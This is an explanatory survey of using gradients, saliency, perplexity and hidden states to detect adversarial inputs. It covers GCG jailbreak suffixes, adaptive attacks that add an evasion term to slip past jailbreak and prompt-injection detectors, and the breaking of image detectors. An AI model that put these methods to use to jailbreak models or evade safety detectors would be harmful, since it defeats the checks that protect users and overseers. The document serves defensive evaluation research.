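# Turning Attack Signals into Defenses: Gradients, Saliency, Perplexity and Hidden States as Detectors of Harmful Prompts

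## The signals an attacker uses and how a defense is tested

Attackers can build inputs that cause errors in neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers, chatbots and speech recognizers. A change to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it, and a string of odd characters after a question can get a chatbot to answer when it would normally refuse. Attackers often find such inputs by calculating how small changes to an input would affect the model's output, then making the changes that bring the output closer to what they want. Whoever runs the model can make the same calculation, and researchers have tried to use it to detect attacks or weaken them.

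*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to get content its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the model reads them while working for the user and follows them instead of doing the user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whether the attack defeats the designer's intentions or the user's. The NIST guide uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include some attacks by users themselves.

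### Loss, gradient and saliency

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from a chosen target. In training, developers use the right answer as the target and adjust the model until the loss is small, but an attacker can choose a different target.

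For jailbreaks the usual target is a few words of compliance. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, measured how unlikely a model was to open its reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. This affirmation loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening:

L_attack(x) = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

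Here x is the whole prompt, y is the compliant phrase, and y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens. The loss is about 6.9 if the model would begin with the phrase one time in a thousand, and about 0.7 if it would do so half the time.

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and the loss varies smoothly with those numbers. The gradient for one number is the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. Together, these rates make up the input gradient. One backward pass through the network computes all of them, using computation of the same order as running the model.

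In this example, a model refuses the prompt "How do I pick a lock", and the chosen loss is the affirmation loss. The sizes below are invented.

| Token | How | do | I | pick | a | lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the input gradient (invented) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The size of the gradient at each token is the token's saliency, which researchers read as its influence on the loss. For example, a small change to the numbers that represent "lock" could change the loss fourteen times as much as an equally small change to the numbers for "a". Saliency can also be measured for pixels in an image or stretches of sound in a recording. Because it has no sign, it does not show whether a change would raise or lower the loss. The gradient also describes only very small changes, so saliency may not predict the effect of deleting or replacing a word, which is a large change.

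The loss also depends on the model's weights, the numbers set by training, of which the smaller models common in this research have about seven billion. The parameter gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes while the prompt stays the same. Training consists largely of using this gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. A defender can use it to compare prompts, on the theory that prompts asking for similar things produce similar gradients. GradSafe, one of the detectors tested in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), compares a prompt's parameter gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.

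### How an attacker follows the gradient

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual form of the method on images. The attacker chooses a loss that is large when the classifier is wrong, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases this loss, limits the total change so that the picture stays close to the original, and repeats these steps, perhaps a thousand times.

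Text is harder to attack because tokens are discrete. An attacker who took the same small steps from "lock" toward "door" would end up at a point that corresponds to no word. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient to choose which token swaps to try. It leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix of extra tokens. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements that should lower the affirmation loss, runs the model on a sample of them to find the true loss, and keeps the best one. Over many rounds, the compliant opening can go from very unlikely to the most likely start of the reply.

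The attack targets only the opening of the reply because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. Targeting a complete harmful answer would tie the suffix to one wording of one reply. Targeting "Sure" alone would not tie the reply to the harmful request, since a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also produce "Sure".

GCG got Vicuna, an open model of the time, to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviors. Suffixes built on open models also worked on closed models whose weights the attackers had never seen, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. Those models are long out of date, and GCG itself has lost some standing. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG needs 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of 20 tokens. They judged gradient attacks on text still unreliable in 2025 and generally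 recommended reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers instead. A detector tuned to the gibberish in GCG suffixes has little to go on when a person writes the jailbreak in fluent prose, whereas one that computes a gradient for each prompt it checks does not, at least in principle, depend on how the attacker found the prompt.

### The same signal in a defender's hands

An attacker using GCG needs the weights of some model, and often has to use a substitute for the target. The company that hosts a chatbot has the weights of the model under attack, so for each prompt that arrives it can compute the affirmation loss, the gradient and the saliency of every token.

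The simplest defense is a detector, which turns the signal into a score and flags any prompt whose score passes a threshold. A defender can also repair the input by weakening or removing its most salient parts before the model answers. A third defense uses the attacker's kind of search for the opposite goal, to find something protective to add to the input. Robust Prompt Optimization, a 2024 method, finds protective text this way. Finally, a developer can use the signal to generate attacks during training and teach the model to withstand them. Repair, protective additions and training can all change the answers that ordinary users get, so a fair test has to check for lost quality as well as blocked attacks. A detector doesn't change the answers, but it can flag harmless prompts or miss attacks.

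Gradients are only one of several signals a detector can use. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) sorts existing detectors by what they examine. Some use hidden states, the vectors a model computes for each token at each layer. Others use gradients or measures based on output probabilities, such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Others edit the prompt and check how the reply changes, or use a second model as a judge.

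### What the test figures mean

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden behavior. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful when the reply contained none of a list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This rule counts rambling, useless replies as successes, which can inflate the rate. Later studies often use an automatic judge, which also makes mistakes. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies marked as harmful by the judge of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

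Two basic rates describe a detector's performance. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging an input raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. Testers therefore tend to fix the false positive rate in advance. For example, they might score 200 harmless prompts and set the threshold so that 10 of them, or 5%, score above it.

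The 5% false positive rate holds only for inputs like those 200. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated instructions, then applied them to messages real people had sent to chatbots. On these messages, MTK, Zhang and colleagues' hidden-state detector, had a false positive rate between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was protecting.

Many papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC averages over all false positive rates, including those too high for any real service, so it can make a detector look much better than it would be in use. On one family of jailbreaks against the model Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.942 for MTK. With the threshold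 set for 5% false positives on real users' messages, MTK caught only 11.4% of those attacks. Most of the attacks scored just below the threshold, so detection rose from 11.4% to 100% when the actual false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

Even when a detector's measured rates are accurate, readers also need to know what share of traffic is harmful. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, 1 in 1,000 of them is harmful, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%.

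| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the 50,900 flags are correct (950). For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall more than fiftyfold, to about 0.095%.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, a problem known in computer security long before chatbots. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical office network with a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of a break-in. For two thirds of its alarms to be genuine, a detector that caught every trace could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson expected that with many more false alarms than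 that, the person on duty would learn to ignore all the alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) varies the share of attacks for a defense that stops 90% of them and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the defense's interventions are correct. When 0.01% are attacks, only 0.9% are correct, although the AUROC is the same in both cases.

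How much false alarms matter depends on what a flag triggers. Many may be acceptable if a flag only prompts a phone call to confirm a large bank transfer, and checking only at moments like that also raises the share of attacks among the requests checked. Refusing service to 49,950 people to stop 950 is harder to justify. A detector that takes little compute but has a 5% false positive rate could still be useful as a first filter, with its flags sent to a slower, more careful check.

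### Attackers who know the defense

All of these rates depend on which attacks the tester tried. In a static attack, the attacker uses an input prepared without regard to the defense, such as a prompt from a published list of jailbreaks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimizes the input to get past the defense. For example, spotlighting is a defense against prompt injection that marks untrusted documents and tool outputs so that the model does not follow instructions inside them. Nasr and colleagues measured an attack success rate as low as 1% against it with a benchmark's static attacks, and above 95% with an adaptive search. They attacked 12 defenses in all and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

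The requirement that a defense withstand an attacker who knows how it works comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design, as long as the key remains secret. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this rule to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, where they say testers should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. New random numbers generated for each input qualify if their distribution is public. They write that tests against attackers who do not know about the defense have "very limited utility".

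An attacker's access to a model's numbers is separate from their knowledge of its design. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights and can compute any gradient. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees output probabilities or only text. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticized the loose use of these labels, and a "white-box" test may or may not give the attacker access to the detector as well as the model. Few real attackers have the weights of a commercial system, but testers provide them to find the worst case.

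Against a detector, the adaptive attack may need only one extra term. Many detectors compute their score by a differentiable calculation, one in which small changes to the input produce small changes in the score at a rate that software can work out. Such a score has an input gradient of its own, and an attacker can push it down just as GCG pushes down the affirmation loss. Zhang and colleagues write the combined objective as

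L = (1 − λ)·L_attack + λ·L_evasion

where L_evasion is high when the detector would flag the prompt, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At λ = 0 this is ordinary GCG, whose prompts tend to have high perplexity and abnormal hidden states and are easy to catch. At λ = 1 the search produces text that looks innocent and jailbreaks nothing. In between it trades. Say that one candidate suffix has an attack loss of 0.5 and an evasion loss of 0.9, and another has 0.8 and 0.1 (all four numbers are invented). At λ = 0 the search keeps the first. At λ = 0.5 the totals are 0.70 and 0.45, and it keeps the second, a somewhat weaker jailbreak that the detector scores as harmless.

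*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) uses the form L_attack + λ·L_evasion, with an attacker who also knows the detector's threshold. The two forms differ only in scale, so a λ of 5 in this form is equivalent to a λ of 5/6 in the other. The weights are hard to compare across detectors, though, because each detector's evasion loss has its own units.

Zhang and colleagues ran such attacks against four earlier detectors, each with its threshold set for 5% false positives. A prompt helps an attacker only if it both jailbreaks the model and evades the detector, so they multiplied the attack success rate by the share of attacks missed. This product is exact only if a detector catches working and failed jailbreaks equally often. It averaged 60% on Llama-2 and 88% on Vicuna for the earlier detectors, compared with 17% and 13% for their own detector, MTK. MTK ranks a prompt's neighbors, a step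 that has no useful gradient, so the attack had to minimize a substitute for MTK's actual score, which Zhang and colleagues chose themselves.

A missing gradient gives a detector little protection. Nasr and colleagues fed the confidence scores of four prompt-injection detectors back into an evolutionary search that used no gradients, and got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a detector is sound. When a two-term attack fails, the tester may have written a poor second term. Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to add terms to the loss only when necessary, and to check that a better loss value means a stronger attack.

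## Image detectors based on statistics and saliency

Researchers learned most of these testing rules from image classifiers. Early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly mostly failed, so by 2017 several groups had turned to detecting and rejecting altered images, which looked easier. Several of their detectors caught at least 96% of the simpler attacks then in use.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

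Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They rebuilt seven of the detectors from the descriptions because no public code was available.

Three of the detectors use a neural network trained to recognize adversarial images. Another three use principal component analysis (PCA), which breaks data into patterns ranked by how much of the variation each one explains. Two compare the statistics of suspect images with those of ordinary images. Of the last two, one switches off random parts of the classifier, a technique called dropout, and checks whether its output stays the same. The other blurs the image before classifying it.

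Carlini and Wagner considered three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know a detector exists and attacks only the classifier, so the attack is static. A perfect-knowledge attacker has all the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy of the detector, attacks the copy, and hopes the resulting images also fool the original.

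The tests used two standard collections of small images. MNIST has 70,000 gray images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. For each image x, the attack looked for an altered image x′ that minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′)

The first term is the size of the change. The second, ℓ, falls as the classifier's score for the attacker's chosen class overtakes its scores for the other classes, and the constant c balances the two terms. The attacker can also require the chosen class to outscore the others by a wide margin, which gives a high-confidence adversarial example.

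The attack nearly always succeeds in the end, so Carlini and Wagner also measured how much it had to alter the image. Their measure, distortion, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On MNIST, distortion averaged 2.05 for a classifier with no detector. The distortions below are for MNIST unless marked otherwise.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
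|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra class for adversarial images | Catches 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false positives | Distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | Catches 98% on MNIST; as above on CIFAR-10 | Rises from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10 with 28% false positives | Rises from 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
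| PCA of the pixels | Works on MNIST; finds no difference on CIFAR-10 | Fails |
| Classifier that sees only the main PCA components | – | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers, first stage | Catches 62% on MNIST with 37% false positives; 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40% | – |
| Statistical test on a batch of images | Misses batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | – |
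| Density of values in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST; fails on CIFAR-10 | Rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Rises from 2.05 to 3.68; about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Corrects the label of 80% of attacks | No rise |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. The network that examines inner layers, for example, had caught 99% of simpler attacks. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors could get past all ten. On MNIST, a distortion of about 3.8 is large enough for people to begin to notice, but on CIFAR-10 the images altered to get past each detector looked the same as the originals.

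PCA on pixels failed as a detector because it relied on an accident of the data. On MNIST, adversarial images put far more weight than ordinary ones on the lowest-ranked components, which mostly describe the border pixels. MNIST's makers had centered each digit in a larger frame, so those pixels are almost always exactly zero in ordinary images, and the attack had changed them slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and there the difference disappeared. The density detector had a similar problem. It assumes that adversarial images produce unusual values in the last hidden layer, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image looked more typical than its original 80% of the time.

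The dropout detector held up best of the ten. In their first full-knowledge attack, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and minimized it. The detector caught 60% of the resulting images, which alone would have made it look fairly robust. They traced the attack's failures to a term whose size varied too much for the search to work, and replaced it with the average loss over many copies of the classifier, each with different parts switched off. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. They still called dropout the only detector they had not completely broken, because evading it required extra distortion.

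Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. The limited-knowledge attack worked 98% of the time against the classifier with an extra class, with a distortion of 5.3. The same kind of attack on an undefended classifier had the same success rate, with a distortion of 5.1.

### ML-LOO and the spread of attributions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, looked for signs of an attack in how the classifier uses the image. A feature attribution assigns each pixel value a number for its contribution to the classifier's decision. Saliency is one kind, calculated from the gradient. ML-LOO uses another kind, called leave-one-out. It sets one pixel value to zero, runs the classifier again, and records how far the probability of the predicted class c falls:

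φᵢ(x) = p(c | x) − p(c | x with value i set to zero)

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so a full set of attributions takes 3,072 extra runs of the classifier.

In an ordinary image, removing one value usually makes little difference to the classifier's output. Yang and colleagues suggest that attacks tend to push an image into an unstable region, where the output depends heavily on small details. Removing a single value can then raise or lower the probability considerably, so the attributions spread out. ML-LOO measures this spread by the interquartile range, the width of the interval holding their middle half. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the middle half runs from −0.001 to 0.002 for an ordinary photograph and from −0.02 to 0.03 for an altered copy. The ranges are 0.003 and 0.05, and a threshold between them separates the two images.

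This simple version fails on high-confidence adversarial examples because removing one value hardly affects the output when the wrong class wins by a wide margin. Yang and colleagues found that neurons in the middle layers still showed signs of uncertainty even then, so the full detector also calculates attributions for those neurons, using the same runs of the classifier. A logistic regression learns how much weight to give to the spread of attributions at each neuron. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 adversarial ones, and tested it on another 1,000 of each.

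The results below are for Carlini and Wagner's attack on the classifier alone. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and ResNet and DenseNet are classifier designs.

| Images and classifier | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 1.000 | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% |
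| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% |

The AUROC barely falls from the top row to the bottom, while the detection rate at 1% false positives drops from 98% to 7%. ML-LOO still did better than earlier detectors in most comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, a combination of the density and dropout detectors caught only 9% of the same attacks at 5% false positives.

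An attacker who knows that a defender checks attributions can try to control them. Yang and colleagues pointed out this weakness in an earlier detector that fed a map of every pixel's saliency to a second neural network. They wrote that an attacker with white-box access could alter an image to fool both the classifier and the second network at once. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) presented images that a classifier mislabels but whose saliency maps look normal to a person checking them.

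Such an attack is possible because the saliency map, like the label, is calculated from the pixels. As with a text detector, the attacker can add a second term to the loss, here one that keeps the map close to that of the original image. Saliency maps are also known to change greatly when the image changes slightly, which makes them easier to manipulate. They are more stable in classifiers that have had adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), so the instability seems to come more from the classifier than from the method used to compute the map.

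ML-LOO has no second network to fool, but the spread it measures also depends on the pixels, so an attacker could in principle add a term to the attack's objective that keeps the spread small. Each step of the search would take thousands of runs of the classifier. The detection rates in the table do not measure resistance to this attack.

### The odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used random noise to probe the classifier. A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, and chooses the class with the highest one. The odds test follows the gap between the predicted class y and every other class z:

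f_{y,z}(x) = score of z − score of y

The gap is negative, since y has the highest score. The test adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting change in the gap. Because some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, it then measures how many standard deviations this average is from the usual change for that pair. If the result for any z passes a threshold, the test flags the image and takes z as a guess at the true class.

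Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier scores "dog" at 9 and "cat" at 7, a gap of −2. With noise, the scores average 8 and 7.5, so the gap moves up by 1.5. For ordinary pictures of dogs, the same gap moves up by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The altered picture is therefore 3.25 standard deviations above normal. (These numbers are invented.)

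The scores tend to move back toward "cat" because the altered image is still very close to the original. In one experiment, its distance from the original was about 7.5% of its distance from the nearest other image. Most of the points around it belong to the true class, and noise moves it among them. Noise alone seldom restores the right label, but it shifts the scores enough to measure.

On the largest of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the test caught 99.1% of adversarial images from a standard gradient attack, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, it caught at least 99.6% on all five classifiers, with a false positive rate of at most 1.9%. Roth and colleagues also used the test to correct labels, which raised accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

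They then tried an attacker who knew about the test and looked for changes that would fool the classifier on average over 100 noisy copies of the image. Detection fell to 71.4% with 4.5% false positives, still far above the 2% detection rate for dropout in a similar experiment.

Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to zero. They began by splitting the average movement of the gap into two parts:

average movement = average of f_{y,z}(x + noise) + [score of y − score of z]

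The first part is high when noise often changes the label. This happens with attacks that seek the smallest possible change, because they stop just over the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the label back. The second part is high when the classifier is unusually confident, which happens with attacks that make it as wrong as possible. Averaging over noisy copies, as Roth and colleagues had done, addresses only the first part.

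Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched that image's scores. The classifier was then about as confident as it would be with an ordinary image. The standard version of the test detected 17% of these attacks, and a version with ten kinds of noise that needed more computation detected 10%. When they also averaged the matching over noisy copies, the attack always fooled the classifier and the test detected none. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) independently described a very similar attack.

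This method could defeat any detector that examines only a classifier's scores or internal values, because an image that reproduces an ordinary image's values also reproduces every statistic calculated from them. It may not work after adversarial training, which makes a classifier's scores much harder to match to those of another image. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the odds test would do with such a classifier.

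### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

The odds test was one of 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, all from leading machine-learning conferences. By then researchers had largely accepted that they should test defenses against adaptive attacks, and nearly all of the 13 papers included such a test. The figures below are accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images unless otherwise noted in the table.

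| Defense | Original result | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network that keeps only the largest values in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Odds test | Catches 71.4% of attacks | Catches 0% |
| Generative classifier with a detector | Above 0% even with very large changes | Attack always succeeds |
| Image compression, on MNIST | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median attack changes 14.8 pixels, about as many as with no defense |
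| New loss function for training | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Group of networks with error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Group of networks trained to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
| Group of networks with different numerical precision | 13.5%, with larger changes | 1.5% |
| Speech detector that compares transcripts of part and whole | Attack sometimes fails even with unlimited changes | Attack always succeeds, with slightly more distortion |
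| Mixing the input with other images | About 57% | 43.9%, against 42.5% with no mixing |
| Deleting and reconstructing pixels | 35% | 15% |
| Detectors with adversarial training, two versions | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |
| Detector that combines noise with a count of attack steps | One standard attack succeeds 32% of the time | 0%, with no attacks caught |

The first defense deliberately made its gradients useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had shown the weakness of this tactic two years earlier. The last defense used an attack as its signal. It accepted an image only if random noise barely changed the classifier's output and a gradient attack could change the label within a set number of steps. An adversarial image just over the boundary between classes was expected to fail the noise check, and one far past the boundary was expected to need too many steps.

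The detector's designers had tested it with an adaptive attack whose loss had four terms. Tramèr and colleagues thought a search was unlikely to minimize all four together, so they used a simpler attack. They made a high-confidence adversarial image, then searched for a blend of it and the original that passed both the noise check and the step-count check. If a blend resisted noise but took too many steps to reach the decision boundary, they moved it toward the original, and if it failed the noise check, they moved it away. They also found that the detector's code left out a standard operation in the gradient calculation, which made the number of steps a poor measure of distance from the boundary. The defense might have done better without that error.

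After these results, reporting an adaptive attack was no longer enough evidence for a defense, because the designers' own attacks had often used too few steps or a loss that did not match the attacker's goal. Twelve of the 13 teams replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed that the new results were accurate. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with language-model defenses.

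The detectors with adversarial training kept some of their accuracy under the new attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would lower it much further. But the better of the two versions still did worse than ordinary adversarial training of the classifier.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

So many detectors had been broken that it was unclear whether detecting adversarial examples was any easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, given unlimited computing time.

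The proof treats the detector and the classifier as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr turns this system into a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the system on the incoming image. If it gives a label, use that label.
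2. If it rejects the image, search every image within distance ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search area then includes the original x, which the system accepts, so the search always finds an accepted image. By the triangle inequality, the image it finds is at most ε from x, because both are at most ε/2 from the altered image. Within ε of x, the system never accepts an image that it mislabels, so the classifier gives the correct label for every attack up to ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

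A second proof shows the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. Ignoring computing time, detecting attacks of size ε is therefore as hard as classifying inputs correctly under attacks half that size.

Researchers can use this result to check claims about a detector against what is known about classifiers. Tramèr reviewed 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for distortions up to 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for distortions up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another was reported to be robust on MNIST to changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change could replace one digit with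 another.

The theorem does not show that robust detectors are impossible. People easily recognize slightly altered images, so robust classification is presumably possible, and so is robust detection. The theorem also doesn't provide a practical classifier, because no one knows how to do the search in the second step efficiently. A detector could therefore be robust even if no fast classifier matched it. Tramèr thought this unlikely to explain the 12 claims, because the robustness of classifiers seemed to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power, and the construction needs no extra data.

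A detector's claim of robustness can pass the check and still be false. The odds test was one of the two detectors that passed. Its results implied a robust accuracy of at least 66%, which was plausible because the best classifiers reached 79% at half the distance. But Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

The proof requires a proper measure of distance between inputs. It does not cover adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that an attacker places in a scene, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality. It also does not apply directly to a jailbreak that a person writes from scratch, which is not a slightly altered copy of a harmless prompt.

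### Automating the attacks

Finding these weaknesses has taken expert work. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could test every defense thoroughly, because each defense needs an attack designed for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of that work AI agents can do. An agent receives a paper describing an image defense, along with the code, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark scores the agent by the defense's accuracy on those images, so no one has to judge the agent's reasoning.

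To find defenses, Carlini and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 distinct defenses with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified ones from a course on testing defenses.

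In March 2025, an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real defenses. The best agent on the real defenses broke 21% of them and 54% of the course versions. The gap between the two sets suggests that messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Some of the defenses had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the attack paper did not improve its success rate much. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the 2025 rates are a poor guide to what an agent could do now.

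## Using the attacker's gradient to repair images and train models

Instead of detecting altered images, a defender can use the attacker's gradient to repair each image before classifying it or to train a classifier that is harder to fool. Most repair methods have failed under careful testing, but training on attacks has remained effective.

### The anti-adversary layer

An attacker usually changes an image so that the classifier becomes less confident in the right label. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed making the opposite change to every image. Their anti-adversary layer works as follows:

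1. Classify the incoming image x and note the first guess, ŷ.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss for ŷ, and move every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers this loss. Do this twice.
3. Classify the resulting image and return its label.

In symbols, the layer looks for the change γ that makes the classifier f most confident in its own first guess:

γ = argmin over ζ of L(f(x + ζ), ŷ)

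The layer needs no retraining. It hardly affects accuracy on ordinary images, because it pushes each image further toward the label the classifier has already chosen. Each step of this push moves a pixel value by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the attacker in the main tests could change it by only 8/255, or about 0.03.

Alfarra and colleagues reasoned that an image far from the boundary between two classes is harder to push across it. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the layer raised accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7% against an attack that estimates the gradient from 10,000 queries. They then added the layer to five adversarially trained classifiers and ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, three of which use gradients. Robust accuracy, the share of images still labeled correctly under attack, rose by about 19 percentage points on average. For the strongest classifier, it rose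 from 60.5% to 79.2%.

The layer's weakness is that it reinforces the classifier's first guess even when that guess is wrong. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier's first guess is "dog", the layer makes the classifier more confident in that answer. Alfarra and colleagues recognized that any image that fools the bare classifier also fools the protected one. They considered an attacker who exploits this the least realistic case, and argued that the layer would at worst leave robustness unchanged. But the same reasoning means that the layer cannot truly raise robust accuracy above the bare classifier's 60.5%.

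Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, confirmed this in two ways. They prepared attacks on the bare classifier and gave the same images to the protected one, and both had a robust accuracy of 63.7%. They also used an attack that needs only the label the classifier returns for each query. With 10,000 queries per image, robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer. Alfarra and colleagues had measured 86.0% for both classifiers under attacks of this kind. That is close to the 88.0% accuracy without an attack, so Croce and colleagues suspected that the original test had used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too soon.

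### Why a bad gradient can look like a good defense

The layer scored 79.2% against AutoAttack because most of AutoAttack's attacks follow the slope of the loss, and the layer makes that slope almost flat. Suppose a bare classifier gives "cat" a probability of 60%, and a small change to the image lowers it to 55%. The loss rises from 0.51 to 0.60, so the attacker can see that the change helped. With the layer, the probability might be 99.999% before the change and almost the same after it. The loss stays near 0.00001, and rounding errors can hide the difference. The attacker then can't tell which changes help, even though the layer hasn't moved the boundary between "cat" and "dog".

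A poor search raises robust accuracy just as a good defense does.

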